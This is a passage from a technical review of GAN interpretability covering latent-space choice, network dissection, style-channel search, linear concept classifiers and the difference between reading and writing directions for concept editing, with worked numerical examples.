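Even the main comparison supports weaker conclusions than it seems to. The informativeness of 0.99 applies only to clear-cut cases, because the design leaves out ambiguous faces. Disentanglement and completeness depend on the choice of axes. Rotating $\mathcal{W}$ would change both scores without changing the information it contains, so its lower scores don't rule out a clean "smile" direction that isn't aligned with its axes. Some concepts may not have such a direction, since *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found that $\mathcal{W}$ sometimes encodes attributes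 that occur together in the training data as one coupled "style". Because all channels in $\mathcal{S}$ are computed from the same $w$, a channel can also predict grey hair without causing it.

### Where the choice of space matters less

Some recent studies found only small differences between $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{W}$. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Decoder-Based Generative Model's Latent Space* (Mitcheff, Khan and Czajka, 2025) edited generated images of the eye's iris, for example by enlarging the pupil. It searched for a new code for each image and penalized changes to the iris's identity. Image quality and identity did not differ significantly between the two spaces, though the search was faster in $\mathcal{W}$. I would expect this, because a search that checks for side effects at every step can work around entangled coordinates, unlike a fixed direction.

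The choice of encoder, the network that finds a code for a given photograph, can matter more than the choice of space. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) split the codes of face photographs into a common part and a part for glasses, then used a simple classifier to detect glasses from each part. The ideal accuracy is 0.5 for the common part and 1 for the glasses part. With one encoder, the accuracies were 0.52 and 0.98 in $\mathcal{W}+$ and 0.54 and 0.98 in $\mathcal{S}$. With other encoders in $\mathcal{W}+$, the accuracy for the common part rose to as much as 0.67.

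The choice also depends on the task. For copying the style of a reference picture onto a face, *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) found that $\mathcal{W}$ worked better than $\mathcal{W}+$, which produced noticeable artifacts.

### Feature maps for position, style channels for the whole image

Adding a door to one particular wall requires editing the feature map, because the latent spaces have no positions. Bau and colleagues could switch on door units at a single point of the grid. A style channel has one number for the whole image, though its effect can still look local. In the face model, Wu and colleagues found that 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels act mainly on one region, such as the hair or an ear. Most were in the middle layers, much like the object units in the living-room model. But the region depends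 on where the channel is active, and the user can't choose it. In a street with three trees, a style channel for foliage would probably change all three.

Age, expression and gloss usually don't correspond to a position in the feature map, so style channels are more convenient for them. He et al. made ten different pose and expression edits to one face and listed the 50 channels that changed most in each. Together, the ten lists contained only 94 of the model's 4,928 style channels, so a small concept part may be enough for such edits.

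With labelled images, one can choose the layer by measurement. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues trained a linear model to predict gloss from the codes of all 16 layers, then shuffled one layer's codes between images and recorded how much the prediction worsened. This was one of the ways they traced gloss to layer 6. They used a related measure to locate shape and lighting in layers 0 to 5 and colour in layers 9 to 15. The numbers will differ for other models and data, but the same procedure can be used.

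Choosing a plausible group of layers to edit without measuring is riskier. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) added bangs to faces by changing only layers 4 to 7 of 18, and reported almost no change in the layers for gender and makeup. They had locked those layers, which guaranteed this result. Their example images do show fewer makeup artifacts, but they tested only one kind of edit.

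Some applications need both kinds of coordinates. Feature maps preserve fine detail but are harder to edit without changing something else. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* therefore separates the concept in $\mathcal{W}+$ first, then uses the result to edit the feature map. On photographs of people without glasses, adding the feature-map step to $\mathcal{W}+$ raised the identity similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.76 to 0.99 and lowered FID from 41.7 to 2.4.

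## Finding channels that match a concept

Once someone has chosen a layer, they need to find the channels that carry the concept. Each channel is a grid of values over the image, so the simplest approach is to overlay the grid on the image and see what its high values cover. Bau and colleagues turned this into a labelling procedure called dissection.

### Dissection as an algorithm

The procedure takes a trained generator, one of its layers and a segmentation model.

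1. Generate images from random inputs and save the feature map behind each one.
2. Run the segmentation model on every image. The model that Bau and colleagues used can label 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also cut each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit could match the upper half of a person, for example.
3. Enlarge each unit's grid to the size of the image.
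4. For each unit $u$ and concept $c$, choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active.
5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region and the concept's region, which is their overlap divided by their combined area.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.05.

Let $A_u(t)$ be the pixels where the enlarged unit exceeds a threshold $t$, and $S_c$ the pixels that the segmentation model assigns to the concept. Then

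$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u(t) \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u(t) \cup S_c|}, \qquad t = \arg\max_{t'} \frac{I(A_u(t');\, S_c)}{H(A_u(t'),\, S_c)}$$

Averaging over images comes before the division, so an image with a large tree counts for more than one with a small tree. The mutual information $I$ measures how much we learn about whether a pixel is a tree from whether the unit is active there. The joint entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty about both. The information quality ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the two variables are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues choose the threshold on a separate set of images.

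### One overlap worked by hand

Suppose an image has 4 × 4 pixels, seven of which are tree pixels, and the unit has a 2 × 2 grid with values 0.9 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.7 and 0.1 in the bottom row. If we enlarge the grid by copying each value into a 2 × 2 block, we get the following.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 tree | 0.9 tree | 0.2 tree | 0.2 |
| 0.9 tree | 0.9 tree | 0.2 | 0.2 |
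| 0.7 tree | 0.7 tree | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the 8 pixels in the left half are active. They include 6 of the 7 tree pixels, so the intersection is 6, the union is 8 + 7 − 6 = 9 and the IoU is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. The IoU depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Active pixels | Intersection | Union | IoU | Information quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
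| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The information quality ratio is highest at 0.8, where every active pixel is a tree. The procedure would therefore use 0.8 and give an IoU of 0.57, although 0.5 would give a higher one. So a reported IoU isn't always the highest the unit could reach.

### What dissection found

Scores on real generators are lower. In layer 3 of a generator trained on dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images. At that score, an active region the same size as the tables would cover about half their area. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit isn't just matching a texture.

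Many units can match the same object. In that layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and layer 4 of the living-room generator had 65 sofa units. A conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. When Bau and colleagues dissected a bedroom generator at several stages of training, they found more units that matched objects at later stages, which suggests that the generator learns these matches.

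The cut-off of 0.05 is lenient for large objects. If sofas fill 20% of all pixels and a unit is active on a random 20%, the overlap is 4% and the union is 36%, which gives an IoU of 0.11. When comparing generators of different scenes, Bau and colleagues also required the unit and the segmentation to agree on more than 75% of pixels. The random unit agrees on only 68%, so it would fail this test.

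### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on all 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine crowd workers looked at the images that activated it most and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

Dissection gave 154 of these 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases the label matched the word people had used, and most of the other 50 were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". In a second round, workers rated the labels, and most raters accepted 149 of the 154.

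These are good results for an automatic method, but the test covers only units that people could name consistently, so it doesn't measure how often dissection gives a confident label to one of the other 311 units.

### How labelling fails

For the remaining 47 of the 201 units, people agreed on a word but dissection had no confident label. Sometimes the segmentation model lacked the concept. For example, one unit was active on the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some images, and the model has no class for them. A person can easily spot this kind of failure by looking at the images, because the unit is plainly consistent but has a low IoU with every concept. A richer set of concepts should fix it, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends the labelling of units beyond a fixed list of classes.

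The raters may have been wrong about the five labels they rejected. They saw only the 20 images that activated each unit most, while dissection used 1,000. One unit covered mostly sofas in its top images but mostly ceilings in the larger sample, so people called it a sofa unit and dissection called it a ceiling unit. The figure of 149 therefore measures agreement with people who saw a small and unusual set of images. Looking at images from the whole range of a unit's activation, as well as the top, can catch such cases.

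Segmentation models also make mistakes on images unlike those they were trained on. In an older GAN that produced distorted bedrooms, dissection matched units to "sky", "ground" and "building", which are implausible in a bedroom. To filter out such labels, Bau and colleagues computed a separate FID for each unit. They generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated the unit most and compared them with real photographs. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or more removed many of the spurious labels, though the right cut-off depends on the data.

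Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* that matching by overlap also often fails on small regions such as eyes and on layers with coarse grids. In layer 4 of Progressive GAN, one grid position corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. If an eye measures 16 × 16 pixels and the unit is active over the whole patch, the IoU can't exceed 0.25, even if the unit reliably produces eyes.

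### Style channels that act on one region

Each style channel in StyleGAN2 is a single number that scales a whole feature-map channel, so it has no spatial grid to overlay on the image. Wu and colleagues instead used gradient maps, which show the rate at which each pixel changes as the style number changes.

They computed these maps for 1,000 images at a resolution of 32 × 32 cells. For a region $M$, such as the hair, they kept the strongest cells of the gradient map, as many as there are cells in $M$. If $G$ is that set of cells, the channel's score for the region is

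$$\frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|^2}$$

In each image, the channel is assigned to the region with the highest score. It counts as locally active if it is assigned to the same region in most images and to the second most common region no more than half as often.

The score squares the size of the region to give small regions more weight, because a large overlap between two small areas is less likely to happen by chance. The effect is so strong that a channel matching 200 cells of hair perfectly scores 200/200² = 0.005, while a channel sharing only one cell with a ten-cell ear scores 1/10² = 0.01. In a single image, a hair channel could therefore be matched to the ear, and only the comparison across 1,000 images guards against this. Even with this weighting, clothes and hair accounted for more than half of the locally active channels in the face model.

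| Training images | Feature-map style channels | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 31% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 8% |

Faces may do better because eyes and hair, unlike beds, are in nearly the same place in every training photograph. The models also differ in resolution, and Wu and colleagues used a different segmentation model for faces, so the shares aren't strictly comparable.

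Unlike an overlap of activations, a gradient is evidence that the channel affects the region. But it holds only for very small changes to the channel, and it doesn't identify what changes in the image. Wu and colleagues had to look at the edited images to find out that one ear channel controls the ear's visibility and another controls an earring. By their own subjective count, 19 of the 20 most localised eyebrow channels made a meaningful change, but only 6 of the 20 most localised ear channels did.

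### Style channels that shift with an attribute

Their second method starts from examples of the attribute. For each example image, they measure how far each style channel is from its average over all generated images, in units of that channel's standard deviation. If $\mu_u$ is the mean of these deviations over the examples for channel $u$ and $\sigma_u$ is their standard deviation, the channel's relevance is

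$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

In an invented example with two channels and four pictures of smiling people, channel A normally has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and channel B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Values in the four pictures | Deviations | Mean | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 12, 12, 14, 14 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
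| Channel B | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1.58 | 1.3 |

Channel B moves further on average, but channel A ranks higher because it moves by a similar amount in every picture. One of the smiling people has an ordinary value for channel B.

The method needs only 10 to 30 pictures with the attribute and none without it. With so few examples, some channels will score well by chance. If 6,048 channels were unrelated to smiling and followed independent normal distributions, the highest ratio would be about 2 with ten examples and about 0.8 with thirty. Searching fewer channels also helps. For sideburns, smiles and grey hair, Wu and colleagues considered only channels that were locally active in the right region. With 20 examples, more than 92% of the time the top five then included a channel they had already verified.

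They had verified those channels with 1,000 examples per attribute by checking the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. Of 26 facial attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled them without obvious side effects. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did this.

A high ratio doesn't mean the channel causes the attribute. If most grey-haired people in the examples wear glasses, a glasses channel will rank high for grey hair. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues reduced this problem in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025), which applies the same ratio to a StyleGAN2 trained on monkey faces. To find channels for an open mouth, they first subtracted each animal's neutral face from its face with an expression. They then averaged the ratios over expressions with an open mouth, such as screams and yawns, and subtracted the average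 over expressions such as blinks. A channel that shifts with every expression therefore scores low. Changing the top five mouth channels opened and closed the mouth as intended, and changing the top five eye channels did the same for the eyes.

### Does a concept have its own channel?

All these methods score one channel at a time, so they work well only if concepts line up with channels. Some evidence suggests that many do. The 201 units that people could name, the 16 attributes with a clean control, and the high disentanglement score of the style channels are hard to explain otherwise. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) also reports that individual units represent the same concepts in separately trained models, including GANs and image classifiers. If the choice of channel were arbitrary, we would have little reason to expect this similarity across networks.

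The failures are partly due to how people name attributes. Wu and colleagues found no single channel for "young", but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had one, and youth involves all of them. Black hair and blond hair shared a channel, presumably because the channel runs from dark to light. The search also missed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which were among the ten attributes without a control, though the gradient maps revealed a channel for each. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) criticises the StyleSpace search as inefficient and uses gradients to detect the channels for an attribute.

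Even a correctly identified channel may produce only part of an attribute. When Wang and colleagues used one channel to add a goatee, the goatee was incomplete because the channel's feature map didn't cover the whole chin. Their alternative, a "control unit", uses several channels in one layer. They start from a direction that changes the attribute, set it to zero for all channels that aren't active in the target region, and adjust the previous layer so that the remaining feature maps fill the region. To test this, they tried to raise a classifier's score for the attribute by a fixed amount in 3,000 faces. The success rate is the share of faces where the score rose by that amount before the picture stopped looking realistic.

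| Attribute | Success, one channel | Success, control unit | Change inside the region, one channel | Change inside the region, control unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Black hair | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Using only one channel gave worse results on every measure. For eyebrows, more than two thirds of the change was elsewhere in the image. Some of the improvement over one channel must come from adjusting the previous layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using more channels.

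Polysemantic channels, which carry unrelated concepts, are a more serious problem for labelling. Dissection can hide them because it gives each unit only one label. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 50 of sofa and 50 of ceiling, and sofas and ceilings each cover 100 pixels. The unit's IoU with sofas is 50/150 = 0.33, about the same as that of the table unit in the dining-room generator. It would get the label "sofa" even though half of its activity is on ceilings.

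The label "sofa or ceiling" would raise the IoU to 100/200 = 0.5. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas introduced such labels in 2020, combining concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". There are too many combinations to try each one, so the usual search extends only the few best labels at each step. This can miss a concept that scores badly alone but well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives a search that is guaranteed to find the best label, and shows that 10–40% of the earlier labels were not the best available when concepts overlapped. It also describes labelling each range of a unit's activation separately, which might suit the living-room unit that covers sofas when it is most active and ceilings otherwise.

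Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, went further and took such channels apart. One channel in their image classifier responded to both digital clocks and cauliflower. Networks may save space by putting two concepts in one channel if the concepts rarely occur together, since they then seldom interfere. The clue was in the previous layer, where clocks and cauliflower reached the channel through largely different inputs. Hesse and colleagues made one copy of the channel without the cauliflower inputs and another without the clock inputs. Both copies still contain the inputs that belong to neither concept in particular, so a third channel holds only those inputs and is subtracted once:

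$$c = c_{\text{clock}} + c_{\text{cauliflower}} - c_{\text{shared}}$$

The network's output stays the same. Across the polysemantic channels found in that layer, the copy for the concept in the image averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation. The other copy was slightly negative, and the shared channel was close to zero. The method relies on the classifier's class labels, so a GAN version would need another way to sort the inputs.

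Larger networks seem to have more clean channels, but these make up a smaller share of the total. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted units that behave alike in separately trained language and vision models. Models with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many of these shared units. As the vision models grew, their shared units responded to a single feature more often, and their other units did so less often. This last result is less certain because an AI model judged each unit from its 20 top images, the same sort of evidence that led people to mistake a ceiling unit for a sofa unit. None of the models were GANs. If the pattern holds for GANs, picking out channels in a larger generator would work for more concepts but leave a larger share of each layer without a clear label.

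Overlap can't show whether a particular unit is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a unit as polysemantic only if changing it affects the network's behaviour for both concepts, and a unit could be active on ceilings without helping to draw them. The same review describes how interpretability research has increasingly moved from single neurons to directions and other combinations of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the original neurons with a larger set of learned units, and enlarging that set yielded more units that respond to one concept.

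## Finding concept directions with labels

A direction in channel space can capture a concept that the generator spreads over many channels. With labelled images, one can find such a direction by training a linear classifier. These classifiers can be very accurate, but the direction that best predicts a concept is often not the right one to remove from the feature map.

### Linear semantic extraction

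Xu and Zheng call their classifier on stacked feature maps linear semantic extraction. It can also work layer by layer. Let $x_i$ be the feature map of layer $i$, $T_i$ a matrix with one row per class and one column per channel of that layer, and $\uparrow$ the operation that enlarges a map to the size of the image by interpolation. In a generator with $N$ layers, the scores of all classes at all pixels are

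$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \uparrow\!(T_i\, x_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} T_i \uparrow\!(x_i) = T X$$

The sum leaves out the last layer, which outputs the image. The second step holds because interpolation averages over positions while $T_i$ combines channels, so the two can be applied in either order. $X$ is the stack of enlarged feature maps, and $T$ holds all the $T_i$ side by side. For a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, each pixel's vector in $X$ has 5,568 numbers and $T$ has 15 rows, so the classifier has only 83,520 weights.

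The pixel labels came from segmentation models. For each generator, Xu and Zheng trained $T$ on 51,200 generated images and tested it on another 10,000. To measure how much accuracy a linear classifier loses, they also trained two nonlinear classifiers on the same feature maps. The better one passes each layer's feature maps through three convolutional layers and sums the results. The scores below are IoUs in percent, averaged over classes.

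| Generator | Images | Linear | Better nonlinear | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Faces | 65.5 | 66.5 | 1.6% |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 3.2% |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 3.2% |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 69.1 | 70.5 | 1.9% |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 7.8% |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 6.3% |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 1.7% |
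| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 2.6% |

The linear classifier came within 3.5% of the nonlinear one everywhere except on StyleGAN's bedrooms and churches, where the gap was under 8%. Xu and Zheng conclude that GANs encode the objects in an image linearly. I think this is mostly right, but the nonlinear classifiers may have extracted less than a nonlinear model could. The weaker of the two scored below the linear classifier on all six bedroom and church generators, although a more flexible model should do at least as well if its training succeeds.

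Scores also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the linear classifier reached an IoU of 95.9% for skin and 92.9% for hair, but only 22.8% for earrings and 11.1% for hats. The better nonlinear classifier reached 34.0% for earrings, so the linear one missed a lot there. For hats, the nonlinear classifier reached only 12.9%, probably because hats are rare in the training photographs and the generator represents them poorly. For trees in the StyleGAN2 church model, the linear classifier reached 76.3% and the nonlinear one 78.2%.

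The linear classifier needs few labelled images, partly because a single labelled face contains hundreds of thousands of labelled pixels. With 16 images, it reached 88.1% of its full score on StyleGAN2 faces, 78.3% on bedrooms and 73.5% on churches. With one, it reached 69.8% on faces but only 39.8% on bedrooms.

### Classes as cones

The feature vectors that the classifier assigns to class $k$ form the set

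$$\mathcal{R}_k = \{x : T^{(k)} x > T^{(j)} x \ \text{ for all } j \neq k\}$$

where $T^{(k)}$ is row $k$ of $T$. Doubling $x$ doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so $\mathcal{R}_k$ is a cone with its tip at the origin. On the sphere of vectors of length 1, each cone covers a convex patch, and together the patches cover the sphere.

If this is right, it should be possible to segment images without training $T$. Xu and Zheng took 3,000 faces from a StyleGAN, scaled every pixel's vector to length 1 and averaged the vectors of each class to get a class centre. They then gave each pixel the class of the nearest centre. Their example images look reasonable apart from inaccurate boundaries between classes, but they report no score for this test. On average, vectors from the same class also pointed in more similar directions than vectors from different classes.

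The cones make it harder to assign a single direction to a concept. Adding the same vector to every row of $T$ changes all scores at a pixel by the same amount, so the labels stay the same. The training labels therefore determine only the differences between rows, and $T$ contains no unique "hair direction". The direction that separates hair from skin is $T^{(\text{hair})} - T^{(\text{skin})}$, which generally differs from the one that separates hair from hats.

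A second problem with stacking is that the layers in $X$ cannot all vary independently, because the generator computes each layer from the one before. Splitting a single feature map requires directions for that layer alone. The block $T_i$ may not be the best choice, because Xu and Zheng trained it to work with the other blocks. When they added a separate training objective for each layer, the layers near the middle of the network usually gave the most informative segmentations.

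### Editing by searching for a new input

Xu and Zheng also used $T$ to edit images, but by changing the latent vector rather than moving feature maps along the rows of $T$. The user redraws the label map, for example by painting over the hair. An optimiser then searches for a new latent vector whose image gets those labels from the linear classifier, with penalties for changing the colours elsewhere and for moving far from the original vector. In their examples this removed hair, whereas a similar search that matched the user's colour strokes tended only to make it lighter.

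A related search generates new images to fit a complete label map. The scores below measure the overlap between the requested labels and the result, again as mean IoU in percent.

| What guides the search | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on 8 images | 39.4 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| Full segmentation network | 34.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

The linear classifier did better on faces and bedrooms, even though the network that guided the other search also scored the results. This makes the classifier a good guide for a search, but the result isn't evidence that the hair directions control hair, because the search can change every number in every feature map and $T$ only measures the outcome. The edited image always comes from a real latent vector, so it stays in the generator's range.

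### Splitting by orthogonal projection

A concept direction $v$ splits a feature map into two parts at each position $p$. The component of $r_p$ along $v$ is the concept part, and the remainder, $(I - vv^\top)\,r_p$, is the residual. The residual's dot product with $v$ is zero, so a classifier that uses only $v$ gives it the same score at every position, whether or not there is a tree there.

Removing several concepts takes more care. If their directions are perpendicular, one can subtract them one after another. Otherwise a later subtraction partly undoes an earlier one. Take $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $r_p = (1, 1)$. Removing $v_1$ leaves $(0, 1)$. Removing $v_2$ from that leaves $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which again has a component along $v_1$. The remedy is to make the directions the columns of a matrix $A$ and remove them together:

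$$r_p = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top r_p + \big(I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\big)\, r_p$$

This works for any set of directions in which none is a linear combination of the others. In a layer with 512 channels, removing 14 directions leaves 498 dimensions at each position. The residual no longer depends on the order in which the directions are removed, but the concept part is harder to divide between concepts. For example, if the directions for age and gender overlap, some of the concept part lies along both.

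### Conditional editing

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, edit latent codes instead of feature maps to change one concept while keeping another fixed. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with an attribute classifier. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on the codes of 70% of them. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the latent space, and $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to it. To edit a face, they replace its code $z$ with $z + \alpha n$. For Progressive GAN, these linear classifiers were more than 95% accurate on the other 30% and 75% to 90% accurate on the 480,000 faces with less extreme scores.

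Changing one attribute often changes others. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* gives the cosines between the directions in Progressive GAN as 0.49 for age and gender and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. Faces therefore tend to become male as they get older. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of the age direction $n_1$ that lies along the gender direction $n_2$:

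$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2$$

Since $n_2^\top n_1' = 0$, moving along $n_1'$ doesn't change the linear gender score. The cosine between the age and gender directions is 0.49, so the new vector still has 87% of the original length. To keep several attributes fixed, one subtracts the projection onto the span of their directions. In the example images, people aged without becoming male, and gained eyeglasses without changing age or gender.

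The angle between two directions doesn't fully predict these side effects, though. Its cosine is the same whichever direction is used for the edit, but Shen and colleagues found that in Progressive GAN, making a face older barely affected its eyeglasses score, while adding eyeglasses raised its age score a lot.

The method failed in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space. The age direction there was already almost perpendicular to the direction that detects eyeglasses, so there was almost nothing to subtract, but moving along it still added eyeglasses. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* gives this as an example of attributes that $\mathcal{W}$ encodes together. Shen and colleagues also suggest that linear boundaries may be inaccurate in $\mathcal{W}$, where the codes have a more complicated distribution than in $\mathcal{Z}$.

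### Why the best classifier can leave the concept behind

A layer with only two channels is enough to show how detecting and removing a concept come apart. Suppose that half of all positions show trees. Both channels are normally distributed, and within each class they have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Channel 1 averages 1 at tree positions and 0 elsewhere, while channel 2 averages 0 everywhere. The class means therefore differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each class, the most accurate linear classifier uses the direction

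$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

This direction is 42 degrees away from $\Delta$. Channel 2 contains no information about trees on its own, but it predicts most of the random variation in channel 1. Subtracting 0.9 times channel 2 removes that variation and makes the trees easier to detect.

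| What the classifier receives | Gap between class means | Standard deviation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component along (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 87% |
| Component along (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Residual after removing (1, −0.9) | 0.67 | 1.38 | 60% |
| Residual after removing (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

Projecting out the best classifier's direction leaves a residual whose class means still differ by 0.67, so another classifier can detect trees in it with 60% accuracy. Projecting out $(1, 0)$, which detects trees much less accurately, leaves a residual with no information about trees. So even if a direction detects a concept accurately, projecting it out may leave some of the concept in the residual.

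The classifier's accuracy doesn't prove control either, because it doesn't depend on what the later layers do with the two channels. Moving along $(1, -0.9)$ lowers channel 2 by 0.9 for every unit it adds to channel 1. If the later layers use channel 1 to draw trees and channel 2 to set the brightness, this edit will add trees and darken the scene.

A residual can still contain information about the concept even when its class means are equal. For example, if channel 2 varied more at tree positions than elsewhere, a nonlinear classifier could detect some of the trees from it.

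### How much this matters in trained networks

A concept's reading direction is the direction that detects it best. Its writing direction is the direction along which the features shift when the concept appears, and is usually estimated by the difference between the class means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that the two generally coincide only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The latent space $\mathcal{Z}$ meets this condition because its components are independent and have equal variance. Conditional editing is therefore better justified in $\mathcal{Z}$ than in $\mathcal{W}$ or in a feature map, where channels are usually correlated.

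Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues measured the difference in image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), using concepts they could add themselves. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and varied the parts of computer-generated birds. Comparing the same picture with and without the concept gave them the concept's true writing direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, the difference between class means was closer to this direction than the weights of a trained linear classifier were. The linear classifier was better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

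Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading with control in three language models. They tried a range of directions between the two extremes,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$$

where a small $\lambda$ gives something close to the best classifier and a large $\lambda$ gives the difference between class means. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each edit so that all directions disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best reading direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

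A sweep over ten layers in each model gave similar results. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for control were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading were. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mean difference, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the directions matched those used to test them.

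None of these experiments involved a GAN, so they don't measure how large the difference is in a generator's feature maps. But the algebra is the same, and I expect neighbouring channels of a generator to be correlated enough for the difference to matter.

### Using a pair of directions

One way out is to use both directions at once. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learned such pairs for five image classifiers, without labels, but the idea also works for directions found with labels. The reading direction $q$ measures how much of the concept is present, and any change to that amount moves the features only along the writing direction $b$. If we scale the two so that $q^\top b = 1$, this amounts to the split

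$$r_p = b\,q^\top r_p + (I - b\,q^\top)\, r_p$$

In the two-channel example, $b = (1, 0)$ and $q = (1, -0.9)$. The concept part is $(r_1 - 0.9\,r_2,\; 0)$ and the residual is $(0.9\,r_2,\; r_2)$. As with projecting out $(1, 0)$, the residual contains no information about trees. But the concept part now detects trees with the full 87% accuracy. It is also much purer, because projecting out $(1, 0)$ puts all of channel 1 into the concept part, including the 81% of its within-class variance that channel 2 predicts.

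The difference matters when someone inserts a tree. Suppose channel 2 is 2 at a position without a tree. Setting channel 1 to its tree average of 1 gives $(1, 2)$. But when channel 2 is 2, channel 1 averages 1.8 without trees and 2.8 with them, so $(1, 2)$ is even less like a tree than ordinary background is. The paired split sets $r_1 - 0.9\,r_2$ to 1, which gives $(2.8, 2)$. These values are common at tree positions, so they are more likely to be in range.

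With several concepts, Doumanoglou and colleagues train each reading direction to be perpendicular to the writing directions of the other concepts, so that adding sky doesn't change the score for trees. To check the pairs, they altered images to raise a concept's reading score and recorded how the features changed. In the two classifiers they checked this way, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine above 0.7 with that change. Random directions in such a large space would have cosines near 0, so this is good evidence that the pairs belong together. The standard isn't very strict, though, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 46 degrees, larger than the angle between reading and writing in the two-channel example.

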